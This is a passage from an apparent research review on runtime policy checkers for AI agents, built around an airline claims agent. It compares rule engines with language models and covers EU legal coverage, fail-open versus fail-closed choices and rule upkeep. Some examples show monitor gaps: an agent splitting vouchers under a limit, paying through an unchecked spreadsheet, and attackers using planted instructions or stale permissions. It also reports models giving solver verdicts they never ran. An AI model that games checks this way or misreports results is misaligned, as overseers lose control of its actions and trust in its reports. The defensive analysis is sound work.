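The two most comparable results are for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. Its score rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with four Python checks, and from 63.0% to 77.5% with several dozen Datalog rules. Even these results don't show that more rules work better, because the simulated customers also differed. GPT-4.1 played the customer in one study and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other, and Palumbo and colleagues changed the customer's instructions to keep it from ending conversations too early.

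Measuring only how often attacks succeed can miss a drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed. When Sankar and colleagues tested their checker on DTap, a collection of attacks, the agents had permission to read data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

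Some researchers combine the measures. Soteria's figures, for example, count tasks completed without a violation. *ActPlane* (2026) uses an end-to-end score that covers policy translation, enforcement, feedback and the agent's recovery. Such a score helps a company choose a system, but it doesn't show which part failed.

### Evidence from deployed systems

There is some evidence that these checkers work inside real products. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to Copilot Chat, the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, and asked the agent to add a search function to a web service. The agent wrote code that would have let users tamper with database queries, then tried to publish it. FORGE blocked this because no security scan had covered the change. The agent then ran the scan, fixed the fault it found, and published the code. This single demonstration can't establish rates of violations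 or false refusals.

Shi and colleagues ran Progent with three widely used agent frameworks and products, using tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell to around 1%. According to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, ToolGuard is available to developers as a test feature in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Neither the Progent results nor ToolGuard's availability shows how often a checker stops real violations or turns away customers with valid requests.

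The airline could start by running its checker in log-only mode on real claims and having staff judge a sample of the verdicts. This would reveal both kinds of error, but not what the agent does after a refusal. To measure that, the airline would have to switch the checker on for a randomly chosen share of claims and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

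## Is a rule engine still better than asking the model to apply the rules?

The airline could replace the rule engine with a second language model, give it the text of the flight regulation, the facts of a claim and the proposed payment, and ask whether the payment is allowed. The model would work from the original wording of the exceptions, so nobody would have to encode them. It might also account for a circumstance for which the encoded rules have no predicate. Whenever a better model came out, the airline would get better verdicts without rewriting anything.

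An engine, on the other hand, gives two passengers with identical facts the same answer, even a year apart. Its log lists the rules it applied, while a model's explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. An engine is also fast and cheap. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report in *Confidently Wrong* that their engine makes a decision in under a millisecond at almost no cost, compared with two to five seconds and about two cents for GPT-5.4. Two cents hardly matters for a €400 claim, but the seconds add up if an agent makes dozens of tool calls. If a model has to extract the facts first, using the engine also means waiting for that model call.

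### Chains of exceptions

Simpson and colleagues tested eight models on 225 scenarios covering two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance clause for building projects. They did not test every model on every set of scenarios. The models received the text of the rules, and the facts as labelled values, so they only had to apply the rules.

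The citizenship rules offer several routes to qualifying, and the leading models applied them correctly. The spacecraft law is harder because its exceptions have exceptions. Crew members need a pilot's licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs.

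The table shows the share of correct answers. The researchers repeated some tests a month later, with 16 more insurance scenarios:

| Model | English-language requirement (43 scenarios) | Spacecraft (68), March → April 2026 | Insurance, March (58) → April (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% → not repeated | 96.6% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested → 100% | not tested → 100% |
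| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 89.7% → 98.5% | not tested → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91.2% → 88.2% | not tested → 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 75.0% → not repeated | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 79.3% → 87.8% |

In March, every mistake was a wrongful rejection. Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios, and when the researchers ran each one ten times, it was wrong all 70 times. Telling it to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from 7 to 4 but increased wrongful approvals from 0 to 20.

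By April, most of Opus 4.6's failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. Simpson and colleagues blame silent updates. That is plausible for Opus 4.6, since chance is very unlikely to explain the change after 70 failures in a row. GPT-5.4's improvement on insurance involved only two scenarios and could be luck. Faults in the testing software can also look like changes in a model. An earlier version of the paper scored GPT-5.3 at 27% on a small set of insurance scenarios, later corrected to 64%, because the software had cut off some answers. The researchers also withdrew a finding about reasoning effort that they couldn't reproduce.

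Even so, an airline that relied on a model would have to keep testing it. It might also be unable to reconstruct an old decision if the provider had withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3 between the two rounds.

The researchers wrote 20 more insurance scenarios to make the test harder. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it didn't reason at length. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the models, but a rule engine could have corrected at most two answers for any of them.

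### What the engine's perfect score means

The engine scored 100% on every set, but it ran the rule fixtures, the same encoded rules that define the benchmark's correct answers. Its score therefore shows that it executes those rules without error, but not that they match the law. If the fixtures misstated the British Nationality Act, the engine would still score 100%, and a model that read the Act correctly would lose points.

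An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios and checked the encoding. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance specialist validated them. All three authors work for Aethis, the company that develops the engine.

Their second experiment is a better test because the correct answers come from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks compiled by other researchers. A language model wrote the rules for nine tasks and Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts, so either step could introduce errors. With the engine applying the rules to those facts, 94.8% of 949 cases were right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 working alone. GPT-5.4 got 62.7%, largely because the standard prompt made it answer "yes" too often. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9%.

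The engine's advantage depended on the type of task:

| Correct answers | Engine's route | Opus 4.7 alone | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks that combine several conditions (99 cases) | 96 | 88 | 75 |
| Six tasks chosen at random, mostly classifying one clause (850 cases) | 804 | 791 | 796 |

The differences in the second row could be due to chance. Those in the first row are larger, but the researchers had seen these 99 cases while adjusting the guidance for the engine's route. In one of the three tasks, the model decides whether evidence is hearsay. Adding the engine raised Sonnet's accuracy on this task from 76.6% to 90.4%, but Opus, which was already more accurate without the engine, improved only from 83.0% to 86.2%.

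### The same formulas, with and without a solver

When the rule-engine approach gives a wrong answer, the error may be in the encoding or in the reasoning that follows it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error using 610 examples based on real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause establishes the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

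Five models translated the examples into logical formulas. An SMT solver then evaluated the formulas, and the model that had written them also gave its own verdict on them. Because both started from the same formulas, a difference between their verdicts can't come from the translation. The models also judged the original text directly:

| Model | Model reads the text | Model reasons over the formulas | Solver evaluates the formulas |
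|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver seems to do worse than the models partly because some programs never produced a usable result. After three repair attempts, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's still failed, and the scoring counted them as errors. All of Claude's programs eventually ran. However, the paper's breakdown of the solver's wrong verdicts for Claude adds up to 12% of the examples, while the solver's 74.5% accuracy implies 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, the solver did better than Claude's own reasoning.

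The direction of the errors is clearer. Claude treated an open question as established in 20.3% of the examples when it read the text directly, while the solver did so in only 3.9%. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this doesn't bar the recipient from using the information for purposes the agreement doesn't state, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. A reader might infer that it does, but a solver leaves the question open unless somebody supplies the missing assumption.

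A lawyer might well accept the inference, so the benchmark's strict labels favour the solver's caution. The annotators had agreed on the strict definition but still gave different labels in 19% of cases. An equally cautious checker would make fewer false acceptances and more false refusals.

The solver doesn't assume what the formulas leave out, but it also doesn't check whether they match the original text. In one example, a clause required the parties to return all materials on request, and the translation added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't contain. A solver would reason correctly from these added premises, but its conclusions could still misstate what the clause requires.

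When asked for the result of running the solver on the formulas, the models often gave a definite verdict where an actual run left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its frequency ranged from 15.3% with GPT-OSS to 52.5% with Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid programs). Some of these verdicts were correct, which helps explain the models' higher scores. But a company that needs a derivation it can inspect still has to run the solver.

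### Three judges of the same tool calls

If the facts are already structured and the rules are complete, the choice of judge may not matter much. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three judges on identical facts about tool calls: a set of rules for answer set programming, ordinary code with hand-written checks, and GPT-OSS-120B with the policy in its prompt. All three classified all 20 scenarios correctly, including sequences of calls that are unsafe only in combination, such as reading database records and then updating a project on an outside service.

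The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that all three judges implemented the same policy. Without explicit rules in its prompt, the model got 15 of 20 scenarios right, with four false refusals and one false acceptance. The ordinary code got 16 right without its rules about combinations, and allowed four unsafe sequences. So the model needed the policy spelled out, as the code did, but not in a formal language.

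In a second test, the judges decided which of 16 tools to admit before any agent used them. With the most detailed facts, the answer-set rules and the model each rejected seven of the eight malicious tools and two of the eight harmless ones. The ordinary code rejected all eight malicious tools, but also five harmless ones.

### What newer models can do

The newest model in these three comparisons is Opus 4.7, which Simpson and colleagues tested in April 2026. By December, the comparisons were about eight months out of date, and most of Opus 4.6's failures on the spacecraft rules had disappeared within just one month.

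*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of rule application, tested 11 models in October, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on 240 tasks with facts spread over several files. The agents could search the files and run code. The study did not compare the models with a rule engine or test a Claude model, but one setting supplied the verified rules, so the agent only had to find the facts and apply the rules. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86.4 out of 100 on tax, 69.2 on games, 43.1 on procurement and 25.2 on PostgreSQL, a database system. The score for each correct answer also depends on another model's rating of the reasoning, so these are not simple accuracies.

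When agents also had to find the rules, the average score of all 11 models fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most 3 rules to 23.6 on tasks with at least 14. The number of rules can't fully explain the drop, because tax tasks had the highest scores even though they needed about 12 rules on average, more than any other domain except PostgreSQL. Being able to write and run a calculation probably helped.

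*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 96 scenarios that combine rules containing exceptions, conflicts and priorities. The best model earned about 54% of the available points. The points cover the quality of the whole answer, so the models may have reached the right conclusion more often than that.

Newer models also have trouble choosing the right version of a law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced older statutes in 2021. Many of these disputes still fell under the old law because of when the events took place. The models had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. Across all reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 0.41 out of 1 on old-law cases and at least 0.68 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 0.32 on old-law cases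 and at least 0.67 on new-law cases.

The earlier models in the study correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which version of a law applies. Reminding GPT-5.4 to consider the dates raised its old-law score from 0.20 to 0.47 at medium reasoning effort. The airline could face the same problem once the amended flight regulation applies, if claims for earlier flights are still open. A rule engine always checks the date to select the version, though somebody has to decide which date counts.

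### Which method for which task

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, compared direct answers with Prolog programs written by the same model. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on sets of 28 to 80 difficult questions. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, and the others give F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers:

| Task | Direct answer | Model's own Prolog | Prolog after worked examples |
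|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Airline baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Does a statement about tax follow? | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Does an immigration appeal succeed? | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Questions on housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Prolog generally helped with the tax and baggage-fee calculations but not with the immigration appeals, which require weighing several legal criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception on tax, scoring 41.2% when it answered directly and 21.9% in Prolog, though most of these scores have a margin of error of 10 to 20 points. On baggage fees, its accuracy rose from 6.2% for direct answers to 85.8% in Prolog with worked examples. That comparison favours Prolog because the direct prompts had no examples. Without examples, only 5.7% of Claude's Prolog answers were right.

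The housing result is also odd, since a score of 18.4 is far worse than guessing would get on yes-or-no questions. Either the selection favoured questions that models get wrong when they answer directly, or some reference answers are wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits and revises benchmarks for policy decisions.

That audit includes a calculation that suits an engine well. Under the US bankruptcy rules it uses, each spouse can protect $1,475 of any property, plus up to $13,950 of whatever remains unused from a $27,900 allowance for the home. Protecting more of the home can leave less protection for everything else, so many combinations have to be compared to find the best one. Once somebody has encoded the rules, a solver can find it exactly.

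An engine is still better for long numerical rules and nested exceptions if the rules are stable and the company can check the encoding. Some rules already have a tested encoding. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a conventional tax engine to produce the correct answers for US tax returns, and found that the best model calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly. Newer models are probably much better at this, but a company that already has such an engine gains little by replacing it with a model.

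For judgments about meaning, however, an engine can only pass on the answer a model or a person gives it. The airline's engine should therefore work out the amount, the notice period and the limits on replacement flights, but not whether the cause was extraordinary.

The airline can also have a model judge the whole claim from the regulation's text, and send the claim to staff if the model and the engine disagree. In the tax experiment, this kind of double check let no wrong answers through but left more than half of the cases to a person. A stronger model should disagree with the engine less often, and the remaining disagreements may point to mistakes in the encoded rules.

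## Which violations escape a checker whose rules and facts are correct?

If the airline's encoded rules match the law, its facts are true and its engine makes no mistakes, every verdict the checker returns is correct. The airline can still break the law, because the checker never returns a verdict on some violations, and others consist of steps that the rules permit.

| Gap | Example | Partial remedy |
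|---|---|---|
| A channel the checker doesn't see | The agent adds a refund to a spreadsheet from which finance staff make payments every Friday | Remove the agent's access to the spreadsheet, and compare the money paid out with the checker's approvals |
| A law nobody encoded | The agent forwards a passenger's medical note to a hotel, and the rules cover only compensation | List everything the agent can do and the laws each action may involve |
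| A duty breached by doing nothing | The agent never answers a valid claim | Keep a register of deadlines that alerts a member of staff |
| Harm assembled from permitted steps | Vouchers above €100 need approval, so the agent gives one passenger five vouchers of €90 | Limit the total as well as each voucher |
| A statement instead of an action | The agent tells a stranded passenger that the airline will pay for any hotel | Check written answers as well as tool calls |
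| An open standard such as "reasonable care" | The agent books a hotel that meets every encoded condition, but it has only stairs and the passenger uses a wheelchair | Encode minimum requirements and send unusual cases to a person |

A control can check only the actions that pass through it, so *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares a control's records with the operating system's to find the actions it missed. The airline can similarly compare its approvals with its bank statements. Any payment without a matching approval must have gone through another channel.

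A limit on the total stops the five vouchers, but only because somebody foresaw them. The agent could stay below the limit by adding free seat upgrades, and the monitor would then need a rule about the combined value of vouchers and upgrades. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of attacks on agents which found that existing defences don't prevent harm done entirely with permissions the agent legitimately holds.

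The register of deadlines has a similar weakness, because it can't track a deadline until something records the claim. This can happen automatically for claims made through the website, but not for a letter that nobody scans. Even when a monitor raises an alarm, it can't make the agent act. A check on written answers would catch the promise about hotels only if the encoded policy has a variable for hotel costs, just as the check on late homework needed a variable for whether the doctor's note was genuine.

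The hotel with stairs is a harder case because no list of conditions is equivalent to "reasonable care". A new condition about wheelchairs would fix this case, but it wouldn't catch an agent that sends a family with a baby to a hotel two hours away at midnight.

Companies often replace such standards with numbers. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated tests for duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of qualities such as robustness, so experts had to choose the thresholds. On one chatbot, the tests reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit. The process took 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing flagged failures. However, a system that passes has met only the experts' thresholds, which a court may decide were too low. *SARC* (2026), a framework that compiles legal duties into runtime checks,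 takes the interpretation of the statute as given and acknowledges that lawyers dispute it.

Sometimes the standards that spell out a legal requirement are published shortly before it applies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software products to have an "appropriate level of cybersecurity". Nannini and colleagues point out that most of the general technical standards that will explain this phrase are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the full requirements apply.

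### How much of the AI Act do compliance tools cover?

One measurement of legal coverage comes from tools, offered by several organisations, that tell a company which duties the AI Act imposes on its AI system. These tools assess a description of the system, not an agent's individual actions, so the results don't carry over directly to runtime checkers. The results still show which parts of a law developers tend to encode and which they leave out.

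Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and selected 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as documentation or test results. The researchers then looked for 18 articles of the Act in what each tool asks and reports:

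| Subject | Articles | Tools that cover each article |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; which systems are high-risk | 5, 6 | 10 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; which general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 50, 51 | 9 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 53, 55 | 6–7 |
| Staff training; duties of providers of high-risk systems | 4, 16 | 6 |
| Duties of companies that use high-risk systems | 26 | 5 |
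| Risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 9–15 | 4–5 |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights; registration | 27, 49 | 3 |

On average, a tool covered about 9 of the 18 articles. Only one of the eight questionnaires covered any of Articles 9 to 15, because no short questionnaire can establish whether a system's training data are suitable or its logs complete. A few questions can establish whether a system screens job applicants and is therefore high-risk, so a company could learn that its system is high-risk without learning much about what it has to do.

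The study gives no overall rate of agreement with the law, because the right answer often depends on facts and exceptions that the test scenarios didn't specify, but it does report clear errors. One questionnaire treats all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers its use by law enforcement in public places. A private company that uses the technology therefore gets the wrong result if it answers truthfully, and can continue the questionnaire only by denying that use. A chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, but classified it correctly when running on GPT-5.

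None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports, one from each questionnaire for each of six scenarios. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate in legal advice, but the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the question. The researchers selected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved since.

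### One refund, several laws

Nannini and colleagues count at least ten other EU instruments that may apply to an agent at the same time as the AI Act, depending on what the agent does.

Suppose the airline's agent reads a passenger's email, looks up the booking, pays compensation and confirms the payment by email. The flight regulation determines whether the airline owes the money. The GDPR applies because the agent handles names, bookings and payment details. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that reads email may also fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. The AI Act requires the airline to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, and the EU's rules on payments can apply because the agent connects to a payment service. If the checker contains only the flight regulation, its approval does not show that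 the agent complied with the other laws.

More laws can apply after an incident. In one of the paper's examples, a healthcare agent exposes patients' data through a compromised connection. EU cybersecurity law (the NIS2 Directive) requires an early warning within 24 hours, and the GDPR requires a report to the data-protection authority within 72 hours. If the organisation using the agent is a financial company, a third law, DORA, adds another deadline. Each report goes to a different authority in a different format. A checker on tool calls would miss violations of all three duties, because the duties start with the incident and the organisation violates them by not reporting it.

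Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should therefore begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The agent's internal design matters much less. The same model with the same ability to call tools faces the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems if it screens job applicants, but only duties of transparency if it summarizes meetings. For each tool, they ask four questions:

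- Does it process personal data? If so, the GDPR applies.
- Does it connect to a product such as a smart meter, or to a related service? This can bring in the Data Act, which governs access to the data that such products generate.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? This can bring in the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? That sector's rules then apply as well.

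These questions are a good start, but none covers whether a tool reads private messages. They would therefore miss the ePrivacy Directive, even though the same paper says the directive gets too little attention in writing on compliance. The paper is a legal analysis, so it doesn't measure how many violations an inventory prevents. Still, the airline can list all of its agent's tools, which it can hardly do for every law that might apply, and a lawyer can then examine each tool.

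The inventory stays complete only if the agent can't acquire new tools. Some agents can find and connect to tools outside their original catalogue, and nobody will have asked the four questions about those. The airline should therefore block any tool that isn't in the inventory.

### When the checker can't decide

Even a checker with correct rules sometimes lacks a fact, perhaps because a database is down. It can then allow the action (fail open), refuse it (fail closed) or pass it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm would come from allowing a violation or refusing a permitted action.

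Let p be the probability that the action breaks the rule, V the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false refusal. Then

```
expected cost of allowing  =  p × V
expected cost of refusing  =  (1 − p) × R

refuse if  p × V > (1 − p) × R
that is,   p > R ÷ (V + R)
```

Suppose the agent proposes a payment of €400, but the record of earlier payments is unavailable, so the checker can't tell whether the airline has already paid this passenger. A second payment would cost the airline €400. Refusing a payment that is due would cost about €60 in complaints, staff time and inconvenience to the passenger. Refusing is therefore cheaper only if the probability of a duplicate is above 60 ÷ 460, or about 13%. If 2% of proposed payments are normally duplicates, allowing the payment (failing open) has an expected cost of €8, compared with €58.80 for refusing it.

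Asking a member of staff to review the payment may cost less than either automatic choice. If they can find the answer in the bank statements for €5 worth of time, and always get it right, a review is cheaper whenever p is between 1.25% (5 ÷ 400) and about 92% (1 − 5 ÷ 60). At night, when nobody is available, the airline would let the payment through.

The 2% duplicate rate in this calculation comes from ordinary days and may not hold during an outage. Someone who noticed the outage could resubmit old claims, and refusing payment would be cheaper once more than 13% of the proposed payments were duplicates. The airline could limit the risk by capping the number of payments it makes while the record is down.

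Failing closed suits other actions, such as deletions, where a mistake would cost far more than a delay. If wrongly deleting a set of bookings would cost €20,000 and a delay would again cost €60, the threshold for refusing falls to a 0.3% chance that the deletion is wrong.

The costs should include those to passengers. If the airline counted only its own, refusals would seem to cost less than they do, because some passengers give up their claims. The law may also have settled the question. When the cause of a cancellation is unknown, the regulation puts the burden of proof on the airline, and the airline can't use its own cost estimate to reverse that.

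*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a policy in Rego that has all three outcomes. If the instruction comes from the person the agent works for, the agent can read and draft without review, but a person must review every order, payment and deletion because these are irreversible. If the instruction comes from retrieved content, such as a web page, the policy refuses anything irreversible and sends even a request to read data for review, since somebody may have planted the instruction. The drawback is a queue of cases waiting for review. The book recommends setting the thresholds by the ratio of possible harm to the cost of a review, by the same logic as the calculation above.

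When an action is queued for review, Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the steps that depend on it. While a payment waits, for example, the agent can still rebook the passenger. They also cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that human overseers may be blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. A reviewer who has ten seconds for each payment and can't see the booking is in that position, and the assumption that reviewers are always right no longer holds.

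### What security agencies recommend

On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined CISA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in publishing guidance on agents (NSA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that a central policy decision point verify the agent's identity and authorization at runtime for each request.

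The agencies' reason is that an earlier "allow" can become outdated. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up, and the company adds a scheduling component from another firm. An attacker compromises that component. Because the agent keeps relying on its stored permissions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the airline checks an agent's permission to make payments only in the morning and a supervisor withdraws it at noon, the agent can keep paying until evening. A policy engine decides in milliseconds, so there is little reason to store the answer.

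The agencies recommend that the agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. They want human approval before actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as system resets and the deletion of important records. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. This advice is stricter than the cost calculation, which would let the €400 payment through at night. The agencies had critical infrastructure and defence in mind, where V is far larger.

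They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which might well rule out the airline's claims agent. The guidance illustrates the risks with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much its recommendations reduce those risks.

### Keeping the rules current

Checking every call doesn't help if the rules are out of date. From 23 October 2027, the airline will need both versions of the flight regulation while old claims remain open. Each encoded rule therefore needs to specify a start date, an end date and the event those dates refer to, such as the flight or the claim.

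The date on which a legal duty takes effect can change at short notice. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August, and the European Parliament and the Council both wanted to delay them. The amendment postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 came into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026). A company that had encoded the original date then had six days to correct it before 2 August.

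Rules are harder to maintain when nobody knows where they all are. *Policy Cards* (2025) observes that companies spread their obligations over contracts, risk registers and process documents, so the policies that agents follow gradually diverge from those the company has adopted. It proposes a single machine-readable file for each agent, which programs can validate and compare with earlier versions. Tao and colleagues recommend that compliance tools link every rule to its legal source and let users repeat an old assessment after the law changes. Before switching to new rules, the airline could run last month's claims through both versions and check that the only verdicts that differ are those the amendment was meant to change.

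Comparing the current policy with the original can also reveal changes that nobody would notice one at a time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that introduce an agent only to support human decisions, then gradually drop confirmations and raise limits. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system without anyone having decided to grant them, while the company still supervises it as a cautious pilot project.

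Rules from different countries can also conflict. If one country permits an action and another forbids it, the airline can comply with both by not acting. A checker can therefore apply the prohibitions of every applicable country, though it will then refuse some actions that most of those countries allow. This doesn't work when one country requires what another forbids, as when a court orders the airline to hand over passenger records that a foreign privacy law forbids it to export. Ranking the rules, as AgenticRei does, won't settle this either, because head office has the authority to rank its own rules but not the laws of two countries. The checker should hold the action and pass the conflict to a lawyer.

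If a passenger or regulator challenges a decision, the airline has to show which rules were in force. A fingerprint of the rule files, like the one in AgenticRei's log, can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate it, so the airline must also keep every old version. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the log records which attributes the engine used but not their values, so an auditor can identify the rules but can't repeat the decision. They also acknowledge that the system only adds entries to the log and can't prove that nobody altered them later. The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

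To repeat a decision, the airline would have to store the facts too, including the passenger's name, booking and perhaps medical details. Nannini and colleagues warn that logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions can violate the GDPR's requirement to keep no more personal data than necessary. The airline could store a reference to the booking instead of a copy, but the reference is useful only if the booking system keeps its old values. Otherwise, a later correction to the time of a notice would make a sound decision look wrong.
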